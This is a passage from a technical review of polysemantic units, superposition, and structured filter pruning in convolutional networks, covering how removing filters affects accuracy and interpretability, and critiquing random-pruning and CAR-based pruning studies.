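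This example needs a unit that can output negative values, such as one in the last convolution of a residual block, whose output joins the shortcut before any ReLU. Most convolutional units end in a ReLU, which would erase the second feature. Elhage and colleagues found that units also share features in that setting, but in a more complicated way. They trained networks with five ReLU units on ten features of unequal importance. When each feature was present at least half the time, every unit encoded one feature. At frequencies between 20% and 50%, three units still encoded one feature each, and the other two jointly encoded three. At 5% to 8%, all five units were polysemantic and together encoded eight features.

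The same paper points out that the share of polysemantic units in the image classifier InceptionV1 grows with depth. A natural explanation is that later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. If so, removing filters should reduce the interpretability of units more in late layers than in early ones.

Common features can merge as well. Shi and colleagues describe a reply, published alongside *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Tom McGrath calculates the exact loss for two features in one dimension when the network has no bias terms. When both features are common and important, the best solution can give them nearly equal weights of the same sign, even if they are uncorrelated, so the unit's output is a blend of the two.

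### Other causes of polysemantic units

A unit can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, distinguish two cases in which each unit responds to several features. The features' directions may be at right angles to each other but rotated away from the units' axes, as in the 45-degree linear example above. Or the directions may overlap, which they must do if there are more features than units. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, and this has led to confused research proposals.

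The two causes of mixed units lead to opposite predictions. If units are mixed only because the axes are rotated, a penalty might turn the axes back without any loss, but if features outnumber units, removing units makes the mixing worse. Examples alone cannot show which cause is responsible. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the case of a unit near the end of the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and attributes such units to a change of basis. The rotation experiment is evidence against the idea that the axes of convolutional networks are arbitrary, but some features could still lie between them.

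Polysemantic units can also arise by chance. Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when there are enough units for every feature. The random initial weights make one unit slightly more responsive to a given feature than the others, and training increases the difference. If the same unit starts out most responsive to two features, it may end up representing both. In a layer of m units, any two features start on the same unit with probability 1/m. For 256 features, that is about 128 colliding pairs on average with 256 units, but only 8 with 4,096 units, and not all of these pairs stay together. This is a reason to train a wide network and prune it afterwards instead of training a small one from the start. However, photographs contain many features, and the effect is easiest to produce when each input contains only one, so that sharing a unit does no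 harm.

Sparsity penalties on activations, the outputs of units, raise related problems. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks with an ℓ1 penalty on the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. In the work of Lecomte et al., however, regularisation helps make accidental sharing permanent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations using a few active units at a time. Its theory attributes their polysemantic units to features that often occur together. None of these results concerns a penalty on filter weights, so they are at most a warning that sparser filters are not automatically easier to interpret.

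Merging related features may not count as harm. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto et al. (2026) in which correlated features cluster when a layer is narrow or trained with weight decay. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* uses "polysemantic" only for units that respond to unrelated features. A unit that merges five breeds of dog would not be polysemantic in this sense and might score well as a dog detector, even though the network could no longer tell the breeds apart.

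### What a layer gives up when it loses units

Scherlis and colleagues provide a way to calculate how features compete for a limited number of units. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. A feature whose direction overlaps with no other has capacity 1, and two features that share one unit equally with opposite signs have ½ each. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the number of units. In their model, which uses squared activations instead of ReLUs, the best capacity for a feature of importance v is

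C = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v/μ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when they are rare, and μ acts as a price that rises until the capacities fit into the available units. The formula applies when k is above 3. For features that are simply present or absent, k = 19 corresponds to a frequency of about 5%. Four such features with importances 9, 3, 3 and 1 would receive the following capacities.

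| Units in the layer | Feature with v = 9 | Feature with v = 3 | Feature with v = 3 | Feature with v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

When one unit is removed, the most important feature keeps a dimension to itself, and the other three, including the least important, share the remaining two. If k is 3 or less, which for such features means a frequency between about 21% and 79%, sharing never helps in this model. The layer then drops its least important feature and represents the others as cleanly as before. Whether removal harms the surviving units therefore depends on how rare their features are, which nobody knows in advance for a trained network. Capacity also ignores rotation, so even a feature with capacity 1 may not line up with a unit.

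Removing units could still raise the share of clean ones by selecting which units remain. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The units that carried the most important features tended to stay clean, while a few others became highly polysemantic, carrying many unimportant features. A method that deletes the least important units would delete those polysemantic units first. The layer would then look clearer although none of the remaining units had changed, and the network would lose several minor features with each deletion. This assumes that the method can identify unimportant units, and a filter's norm is an unreliable guide to its importance.

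Sharing can also be hard to detect. Many units in the same experiment had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller weights, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the primary feature. Network Dissection labels a unit using only the top 0.5% of its activations, so a pruned unit could pick up secondary features and keep its label.

### If the removed filters were redundant

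The hypothesis of no effect requires the fewest assumptions. Frankle and Bau raise the possibility that some filters removed by pruning are redundant, such as exact duplicates of others. If the deleted filters were never necessary, as Liu et al. (2019) argue, the network should keep all its concepts and have a higher percentage of interpretable units, because fewer units are left.

A layer's redundancy depends on its width. Zhou and colleagues widened the fifth layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and trained it to recognise scenes. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but many more unique detectors appeared. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units added no significant number of concepts. The comparison is imperfect because they also replaced AlexNet's final fully connected layers with a simpler averaging step, and they trained each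 width from scratch instead of pruning. If a pruned layer behaves like one trained at the smaller width, cutting this layer from 2,048 units to 768 should remove few concepts, while cutting it from 768 to 256 should remove many with almost no loss of accuracy.

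## Compression experiments and the choice of filters

A trained network can lose a large share of its filters and still classify images about as well as before. The usual explanation is that the selection method kept the important filters. If that is right, the remaining filters are a natural place to look for recognisable features. Several groups have tested this explanation by keeping other filters instead and checking whether accuracy falls.

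### What the group penalty removed

Wen and colleagues first tried their penalty on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. It has two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters, and an error rate of 0.9%. A penalty on filters and channels left 5 and 19 filters, with an error rate of 0.8%. A stronger penalty left 3 and 12, with an error rate of 1.0%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so the three networks are about equally accurate.

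In the network reported to have five first-layer filters, the second layer uses only four of their output maps. A filter can therefore survive the penalty without contributing to the prediction.

When Wen and colleagues penalised filter shapes instead, the second layer used only one feature map from the first, again with an error of 1.0%. One first-layer filter is apparently enough to classify MNIST digits with 99% accuracy, though this is probably due more to how simple the dataset is than to the filter itself.

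They also penalised the connections of each unit as a group in a fully connected network trained on the same digits. About 40% of the 784 input pixels lost all their connections, mostly along the border of the image, where handwriting rarely reaches. The removed groups have an obvious meaning because each belonged to a pixel whose position was known before training, whereas a filter has no such meaning in advance.

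On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a three-layer network lost half of the filters in its first layer, 28% in its second and under 2% in its third, and its error stayed at 17.9%. A weaker penalty removed fewer filters and lowered the error to 16.9%.

For the large-scale test, Wen and colleagues penalised the filters and filter shapes of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. They deleted the groups of weights that reached zero and fine-tuned the rest without the penalty. The five convolutional layers ran on average 5.1 times faster on a CPU and 3.1 times faster on a graphics processor. These are unweighted averages over the layers, not speedups of the whole network. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, rose from 42.63% to 44.66%.

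The filter counts below follow from the reported percentages and AlexNet's standard layer sizes.

| AlexNet layer | Filters before | Filters removed | Shape groups removed | CPU speedup | GPU speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 9 | 0% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 256 | 33 | 63.2% | 3.37 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 384 | 156 | 76.9% | 6.27 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 384 | 180 | 84.7% | 9.73 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 256 | 0 | 80.7% | 4.93 | 3.05 |

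Compression removed only 378 of the 1,376 filters, or 27%. Most of the speedup came from removing shape groups within the filters. In the fourth layer, removing 180 filters alone would cut the computation to 53% of the original, while removing the shape groups alone would cut it to 15%.

The fifth layer ran almost five times faster on the CPU without losing any filters. Part of this speedup still comes from removing filters in the fourth layer, because the penalty can also remove the fifth-layer weights applied to the 180 missing maps. But those weights account for at most 47% of the fifth layer's shape groups, and 81% of the groups were removed. Bau and colleagues used this layer when they rotated the axes and asked people to check the labels. Anyone labelling its units after compression would still have 256 of them, each with about a fifth of its former inputs.

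The speedup was smaller when no accuracy was lost. A penalty on shapes alone gave an average speedup of 1.4 times, with an error of 42.53%.

### Ranking filters after training

Li, Kadav and colleagues rank filters by ℓ1 norm after training and use no group penalty, although later papers often cite their work beside that of Wen and colleagues. The argument for this ranking is that a filter with small weights tends to produce weak activations.

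People choose how many filters to remove, and the ranking determines which ones. Li, Kadav and colleagues pruned each layer separately at increasing rates, tracked the accuracy, and then chose the rates by hand, skipping the most sensitive layers.

| Network and images | Error before | Error after pruning and retraining | Computation removed | Error of the same small network trained from scratch |
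|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.75% | 6.60% | 34.2% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 6.96% | 6.94% | 27.6% | 8.69% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.47% | 6.70% | 38.6% | 7.06% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 26.77% | 27.83% | 24.2% | not reported |

The errors after pruning are the lowest that the network reached at any point during retraining, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The reduction in computation also shortened the running time: the pruned VGG-16 classified the CIFAR-10 test images in 0.73 seconds, down from 1.23.

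Li, Kadav and colleagues removed half of the filters in VGG-16's first layer and last six convolutional layers, 1,568 of the network's 4,224 filters. They could remove nearly 90% of the filters in each of those last six layers if they then retrained the network. VGG-16 was designed for large photographs, and on the small CIFAR-10 images its late feature maps measure only 4 by 4 or 2 by 2 pixels. They suggest that so many filters can be removed because maps this small may contain hardly any spatial pattern to detect.

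They also tested whether it mattered how the filters were ranked. On VGG-16, deleting the filters with the smallest ℓ1 norms usually did less damage than deleting random ones, and did so in every layer when 90% of the filters were deleted. Deleting the largest filters quickly reduced accuracy. Ranking by ℓ2 norm instead made no significant difference except in one layer. Of five rankings based on activations, four did worse than the ℓ1 norm, and the fifth did as well only until about 60% of a layer's filters were deleted.

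This is good evidence that a filter's norm carries some information about how much the trained network relies on it. However, Li, Kadav and colleagues describe no retraining in these comparisons, so they appear to measure the damage immediately after deletion. Compression papers report accuracy after retraining, which may remove the difference.

### Deleting filters at random

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, made the comparison after fine-tuning. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 69%, and deleted the same percentage of filters from every layer, working backwards from the last. After pruning each layer, they fine-tuned the network for one epoch (one pass through the training images), and at the end for another 12, using a tenth of the training images.

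| Filters that each method keeps | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Largest ℓ1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Highest average activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Fewest zeros in the activation map | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Output that varies most between images (entropy) | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Entropy multiplied by average activation | 63.7% | 55.0% | 40.1% |
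| Largest gradient of the loss | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only the ℓ1 norm beat random choice at every rate, by about two points. When Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned on all the training images, the gap at the 50% rate shrank to 0.6 points (67.6% against 67.0%). On ResNet-50, random choice beat the ℓ1 norm in all six settings, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Mittal and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences this small are weak evidence for either method.

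When filters were chosen at random, the network also recovered just as fast, and the damage before fine-tuning was similar except in the first four layers, where choosing by ℓ1 norm did less damage. Those layers have few filters, and Mittal and colleagues recommend not pruning them.

Batch normalisation might explain why the norm helped on VGG-16 and not on ResNet-50. It makes a filter's norm irrelevant to what the network computes, and ResNet-50 uses it while the standard VGG-16 does not. But Li, Kadav and colleagues added batch normalisation to their VGG-16 and still found that filters with small norms were safer to delete, so it can be only part of the explanation.

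In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) chose the number of filters in each layer at random but used a criterion to decide which filters to delete. They sampled 100 sets of layer widths and adjusted the remaining weights so that each layer's maps resembled the original ones. They then fine-tuned the five best networks briefly, and the best of those for 25 epochs. They did this with six criteria: the ℓ1 norm, the ℓ2 norm, similarity to the layer's other filters (the "geometric median" criterion), and three estimates of a filter's influence on later computation or on the output.

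| Network (ImageNet) | Computation kept | Error before | Lowest error after pruning | Highest error after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 70% | 26.63% | 26.76% (sensitivity) | 27.96% (geometric median) |
| ResNet-18 | about 50% | 30.24% | 34.50% (geometric median) | 35.34% (sensitivity) |
| ResNet-50 | about 70% | 23.85% | 24.33% (ℓ2 norm) | 24.77% (ℓ1 norm) |
| MobileNetV2 | about 70% | 28.12% | 31.84% (ℓ2 norm) | 32.22% (ℓ1 norm) |

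The best criterion on VGG-16 was the worst on the more heavily pruned ResNet-18, and vice versa. On the last two networks, one of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms ranked best and the other worst, although they measure nearly the same thing. These differences look much more like noise than like some criteria finding better filters. Part of the noise comes from the widths, which also varied between criteria.

Extending fine-tuning from 25 to 100 epochs lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.75 points, more than the gap between the best and worst criteria on that network. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues also list published results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, including an error of 6.31% after 300 epochs for the group-penalty method of Li, Gu and colleagues. Random widths with an ℓ2 ranking reached 6.52% after 50 epochs. Because the training lengths differ, this comparison can't show whether the lower error came from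 the penalty or the longer training.

### Training the small network from scratch

A stronger challenge is to discard the surviving weights altogether. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) kept only the layer widths that several pruning methods had produced. They replaced all the original filters with random weights and trained the small networks in the usual way.

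The small network needs less computation per epoch, so they trained it on two schedules. One had the same number of epochs as the dense network's training. The other added epochs to match the dense network's total computation, but on ImageNet it had at most twice as many epochs. The first four rows below use the widths of Li, Kadav and colleagues. The last uses Network Slimming, which puts an ℓ1 penalty on batch-normalisation scales.

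| Network and images | Accuracy before pruning | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.67% | 92.54% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.69% | 92.89% | 93.60% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |

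In every row, the network trained from scratch on the larger budget beat the one that inherited its filters. This contradicts Li, Kadav and colleagues, whose scratch-trained ResNet-56 did much worse than the pruned one. Liu, Sun and colleagues suspect that earlier baselines used poorly chosen settings and were trained too little.

"Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning" concludes that the valuable product of pruning is often the set of layer widths. In five runs of Network Slimming on VGG-16, each removing 60% of the channels, the widths hardly changed. The second to sixth layers stayed almost intact every time, while the eleventh shrank from 512 filters to 48, give or take three. Networks with these widths matched the accuracy of uniformly thinned networks while using a fifth as many parameters. The advantage often vanished on ResNets and DenseNets, because the method thinned all their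 stages at nearly the same rate.

Removing individual weights gives a different result from removing whole filters. With 60% of its individual weights removed, a ResNet-50 reached 76.09% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning but only 74.91% when trained from scratch, even with the larger training budget. The positions and values of individual weights seem to matter in a way that the choice of filters does not.

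Several later papers dispute the result for filters, mainly because of the training budget. Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned ResNet-34 for 20 epochs at a small, fixed learning rate. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, discussed below, and *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) both revisit this experiment. In *Dynamical Isometry*, the same ℓ1-pruned network outperformed training from scratch when it was fine-tuned for 90 epochs with a decaying rate. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found fine-tuning generally better, and clearly so on ImageNet. But a network trained for 90 epochs before pruning and 90 more afterwards uses far more computation than one trained from scratch, so this comparison favours pruning, much as the earlier one favoured training from scratch.

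*A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adapt the weights while they decide what to remove, do beat random re-initialisation. This objection matters more for group penalties, because they also do both at once. According to *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), the original conclusion strictly covers only filter pruning with layer widths fixed in advance.

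Inherited weights probably help on ImageNet when fine-tuning is long enough. But this is little evidence that it matters which filters are kept, because a randomly pruned network also inherits trained weights.

### Do different criteria keep the same filters?

Agreement among several independent criteria might suggest that the filters they pick are special. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared widely cited criteria and found that several rank filters almost identically. They also found that some criteria score filters so similarly that they barely distinguish redundant filters from necessary ones.

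Both findings can arise even when no filter is special. Huang and colleagues argue, from extensive statistical tests, that the trained filters in a layer roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose that each filter has 2,304 weights, all drawn independently from the same bell curve. The ℓ2 norms then differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5% of their average. Yet the correlation between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms is about 0.94, because a filter that happens to draw large weights scores high on both. Two criteria can therefore agree closely even when their ranking of the filters reflects only chance.

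Li, Kadav and colleagues found that filter norms varied widely in some layers of VGG-16 and little in others. The layers with widely varying norms were the ones that could lose their smallest filters without harm. Ranking filters by norm probably reflects real differences between them in those layers, but may not in layers where the norms vary little. Huang and colleagues add that even the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms sometimes give different results.

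*Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) measures the overlap between two selections as the intersection over union of the weights they keep. Two random halves of a layer would score about one third. When whole filters were pruned from an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, selecting by ℓ1 norm gave more overlap with the ℓ2 selection than selecting by largest single weight or at random. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the two norms, whether or not the filters are meaningful. Agreement between a norm and a criterion based on something unrelated, such as what the filter detects, would be much more informative.

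### What this means for the search for features

At moderate pruning rates, removing filters at random produces a network that works about as well as one pruned by a selection method. The common inference that a method must have kept the filters that detect what matters, because the pruned network still works, is therefore unsound.

Compression experiments do not prove that the selected filters are meaningless. A layer may represent each feature in several units. If four units carry each feature and random pruning removes half of the layer, the chance of losing all four is about 6%, so nearly every feature would survive without a selection criterion. Fine-tuning can also rebuild lost features, so two networks may reach the same accuracy even if one kept its dog detectors and the other had to learn new ones.

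By the same arithmetic, the chance of losing all four units rises to 32% when 75% of the layer is removed at random, and to 66% at 90%. High pruning rates are therefore the most serious objection to the random-pruning studies, because a good criterion should matter most when few filters remain. Li, Kadav and colleagues found that removing small filters worked better than removing random ones in every layer at 90%, at least before retraining. Mittal and colleagues stopped at 75%, where the ℓ1 norm's lead on VGG-16 was no larger than at 50%. They make no claim beyond that range and expect a network to be nearly impossible to restore after losing 90% of its filters. Accuracy tends to fall sharply only at high pruning rates. In *Efficient Network Inference via Hardware-Aware Architecture Search, Model Pruning & Quantization* (2026), a small classifier's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.28% at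 a pruning rate of 70%, and to 93.57% at 90%.

One experiment by Mittal and colleagues tests the role of features more directly. They pruned the ImageNet VGG-16 for a task with only 52 of the 1,000 classes. To keep the filters that matter for those classes, they scored each filter by the average size of its loss gradient over images of the 52 classes. With half of the filters removed, accuracy was 79.5% using this score, 82.0% using random choice and 82.3% using the ℓ1 norm. With 75% removed, the figures were 65.5%, 69.2% and 72.9%.

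A method that used the relevant images therefore did worse than one that used no images. The gradient may be the cause, because it measures how the loss responds to a small change in a filter's weights, not to the filter's removal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a filter with a high "importance" score for a class detects something about that class.

Mittal and colleagues and Liu, Sun and colleagues also did not test the filter-wise group penalty of Wen and colleagues. The most similar method in their experiments was Network Slimming. A penalty can change the surviving filters while it removes the others, so ranking the filters of a trained network is not an adequate substitute for testing one. A fair control would start from the same baseline, delete random filters until the layer widths match those of the penalised network, and train for just as long. Comparing accuracy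 would show whether the penalty's choice of filters helps the task, but finding out whether it favours recognisable features would require examining the units themselves.

### Structured pruning in 2025 and 2026

The compression scores reported by Wen and colleagues and by Li, Kadav and colleagues are now out of date, but their experiments still matter because later work on interpretability borrowed their methods. Current papers test ResNet-50, object detectors and transformers, and many now treat the choice of filters as only part of the problem.

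*PruneNAS* (2026) combines pruning with architecture search, an automated search over network designs. Its pruned ResNet-50 reaches 74.54% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.61 points below the full network, and uses about a third of the computation (1.37 billion multiply-and-add operations per image). A pruned version of the object detector YOLOv8s scores 38.4 on the COCO benchmark, compared with 37.3 for the smaller ready-made model YOLOv8n, which uses slightly more computation. This comparison helps an engineer choose a model, but it doesn't replace a comparison with a network of the same pruned widths trained from scratch.

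Group penalties remain in use, often as one part of a larger procedure. In *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search*, Ghimire, Kil and colleagues (2025) combine training, pruning and fine-tuning in a single run. Their method repeatedly uses a norm-based score to select a candidate subnetwork while a group penalty pushes weights towards zero, and it prunes once the candidates stop changing much from one epoch to the next. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet with little training compute. Stable selection within one run does not show that a run from different initial weights would select filters with similar functions.

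New selection rules keep appearing, such as the structural proximity measure in *SPRUNN* (2026). Some comparisons have also become more careful. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) tested 16 methods in 645 experiments within one framework. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) reran competing methods on two CIFAR-10 networks, using the same trained weights and fine-tuning for each method. In that test, an ℓp baseline reached 93.87% accuracy on ResNet-56 with 40% of the computation removed, and 94.41% on ResNet-110 with 50% removed. For ResNet-50, however, the paper took competitors' scores from their own papers, which used different training recipes.

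Structured pruning has spread beyond image classification. *SPAR* (2026) prunes a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, cutting the model's response time on a small onboard computer from 295 to 171 milliseconds. But reducing a model's arithmetic does not always make it much faster. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026), pruning 30% of an image transformer by ℓ2 norm barely reduced its running time on large images, because the model still had to compare every image patch with every other patch.

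Hardware has weakened the old practical argument against zeros inside filters. Some graphics processors can exploit a regular pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) lists a ResNet-50 with this pattern at 76.20% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.1 points above its dense baseline, with up to twice the speed in the affected arithmetic. An engineer may well prefer this pattern to deleting filters, but it doesn't reduce the number of units a person has to explain.

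## Looking at the filters that survive

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to what its filters detect, so some researchers have looked at the surviving filters. They print the weights of first-layer filters, and for deeper filters they usually display the image patches that activate each one most.

### Strokes in LeNet

Wen and colleagues showed the 5 by 5 first-layer filters of their digit-recognition networks. One LeNet kept five of its 20 filters, which they identified as the five most important detectors of pen strokes. They described the baseline's filters as random and blurry and the surviving ones as "smoother and more natural", and they believed this explained why so few filters were enough.

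Stroke detectors are plausible in a network that classifies digits. But the researchers made the judgement themselves, and they compared all 20 baseline filters with the five survivors, so part of the difference may come from leaving out the weak filters. Since the penalised network started from the baseline's weights, a fairer comparison would match each surviving filter with the same filter before the penalty.

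The filter penalty does not directly favor smooth filters, because shuffling a filter's 25 weights leaves its length, and therefore its penalty, unchanged. It probably makes the pictures less noisy by shrinking leftovers of the random initial weights that do nothing to reduce the data loss. A smooth filter is also not necessarily meaningful. A uniform grey square is perfectly smooth but responds only to brightness. It is easy to tell what a filter for fine stripes detects, even though the filter is rough.

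Wen and colleagues report that deeper filters became smoother too, but they print no pictures of them. For AlexNet, they measured how many basic patterns were needed to approximate each layer's weights, and found that fewer were enough after a penalty on filter shapes. This shows that the filters had more in common with each other, but the shared patterns are not necessarily recognisable.

Pictures of the first-layer filters in the small CIFAR-10 network showed that four of the baseline's 32 filters were blank. The penalty had therefore reduced the number of working filters from 28 to 16, not from 32 as the total count suggested.

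### Removing the filter that costs least accuracy

Reza Abbasi-Asl and Bin Yu have made the most sustained attempt to connect filter removal with interpretability. They use no group penalty. In *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (2017), they take a trained network and score each filter in a layer by its classification accuracy reduction, or CAR:

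CAR = accuracy of the network − accuracy without the filter

They delete the filter with the lowest score, recalculate the scores of all the others, and repeat. Recalculating matters because a filter can become important once its near-duplicate is gone. A score can also be negative, which means the network does better without the filter. Deleting 20 of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters this way takes 1,730 accuracy tests (96 + 95 + … + 77).

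CAR directly measures the effect of deleting a filter, whereas a norm is only an indirect indicator of it. In the journal version, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (2021), Abbasi-Asl and Yu delete half of the filters in one AlexNet layer at a time. Without retraining, pruning by CAR leaves the network 16 to 25 percentage points more accurate than pruning by average weight. They fine-tune only the networks pruned by CAR, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if both were retrained.

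Abbasi-Asl and Yu argue that a network with fewer filters is easier to explain, because people usually explain convolutional networks with pictures of filters. This argument is only about the number of filters. The pictures of first-layer filters cannot become clearer, because Abbasi-Asl and Yu set the learning rate of the pruned layer to zero during fine-tuning, so its surviving filters keep the same weights they had in the full network.

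The number of filters also falls by less than the journal version's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions "an order of magnitude fewer filters", but with fine-tuning and a drop in accuracy from 57% to 54%, AlexNet's five convolutional layers keep 58 of 96, 153 of 256, 214 of 384, 225 of 384 and 176 of 256 filters. That is 40% fewer in total, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned each layer separately, with the others intact. They shrink the layers' storage by factors of 8 to 21 only by adding a second method that prunes and compresses individual weights.

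### How many colour filters were there to begin with?

Of the first 20 filters the method removed from each of AlexNet's first two layers, 17 in the first and 14 in the second responded to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape often matters more than colour for recognising objects. Their shorter paper, *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017), repeats these counts, but the journal version gives 15 for the first layer. The number of first-layer filters needed for 54% accuracy without fine-tuning also rose from 67 in the preprint to 82 in the journal version, so the ranking may have changed.

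Either count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 96 filters were originally colour filters, which Abbasi-Asl and Yu don't state. The table shows what would happen if someone deleted 20 filters at random.

| Colour filters among the 96 | Average number deleted | Chance of deleting 15 or more | Chance of deleting 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 60 | 12.5 | 15% | 2% |
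| 72 | 15 | 62% | 19% |

If half of the filters were colour filters, both counts would be strong evidence that the method removes colour first. If three quarters were colour filters, 15 would be exactly the average for random deletion. The journal version shows the layer's filters in order of importance, so a reader could count the colour filters, but would have to decide which ones qualify.

The preprint contains better evidence that the deleted filters dealt with colour. Most of the classes on which the pruned network did worse have distinctive colours, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster. But this undermines the claim that the filters were redundant. CAR averages over 1,000 classes, so a filter that matters for only a few gets a low score even if nothing else in the network can replace it. CAR would probably rank the colour filters higher in a network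 trained to identify parrots.

### Groups sorted by eye

To study the second layer, Abbasi-Asl and Yu fed the network a million image patches and displayed the nine that activated each filter most. They then sorted the 256 filters by eye into groups with similar patterns, and marked the 103 that the method had removed (102 in the 2017 papers). The method tended to keep at least one filter from every group, which they take as a sign that it identifies redundant ones. They did the same for the third layer, where the method removed 170 of 384 filters.

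Random deletion would also usually keep at least one filter per group. With 103 of 256 filters deleted at random, a group of eight would lose all its filters less than one time in a thousand. Comparing the losses in each group with the average for random deletion is more informative.

| Group | Layer | Filters in the group | Removed | Average if removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal patterns | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
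| Anti-diagonal patterns | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Curvature | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Diagonal patterns | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Dog heads | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Blobs | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |

Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer from the dog heads and blobs that these groups contain redundant filters, but the groups' filter losses are about average. The survival of all 14 diagonal and anti-diagonal filters in the second layer is more striking, since random deletion would keep them all less than once in a thousand times. Their groups are among 11 chosen for display, which weakens the result somewhat, but the network does seem to rely on slanted edges in this layer.

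The groups are less reliable. The 2017 papers sort the second layer's filters into 30 groups and the journal version into 20, and none gives a rule that someone else could use to sort them. The nine patches show only what each filter responds to most strongly, so a filter grouped under diagonal patterns may also respond, less strongly, to something unrelated.

### Naming a filter by the classes it helps

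The short 2017 paper also introduces a per-class version of the index, CAR^c, which is the accuracy that class c loses when one filter is deleted. The classes with the highest and lowest values serve as a verbal description of the filter. Abbasi-Asl and Yu recommend this for late layers, whose filters are closer to the class labels.

Three filters from AlexNet's fifth layer illustrate this. Deleting the first harms classification of "steep arch bridge", soup bowls and other classes, and the image patches that activate it most show smooth elliptical curves. The second matters for classes with insect or bird heads, and the third for long objects, particularly instruments such as the oboe and banjo.

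This index shows which decisions depend on a filter, whereas top patches show only what activates it. But a person still has to work out what the classes have in common. Someone looking for curves can find one in both bridges and soup bowls, but a polysemantic filter would also produce a list of unrelated classes. Agreement with the top patches makes the curve more believable, though the sample is only three filters, chosen from among the layer's most important ones.

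The CAR index may also be noisy. Abbasi-Asl and Yu calculate it on half of their evaluation images. If the full set was ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation images, that half had about 25 images per class, and a single image would change a class's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The top five of 1,000 classes would then include some by chance. Calculating the index on each half and checking whether both give the same top classes would test this.

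### Models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use convolutional networks to predict how the brain responds to images, and they want to learn about the brain from the network's features. Having fewer filters is more obviously useful here, because each filter is a candidate explanation of what a brain cell responds to.

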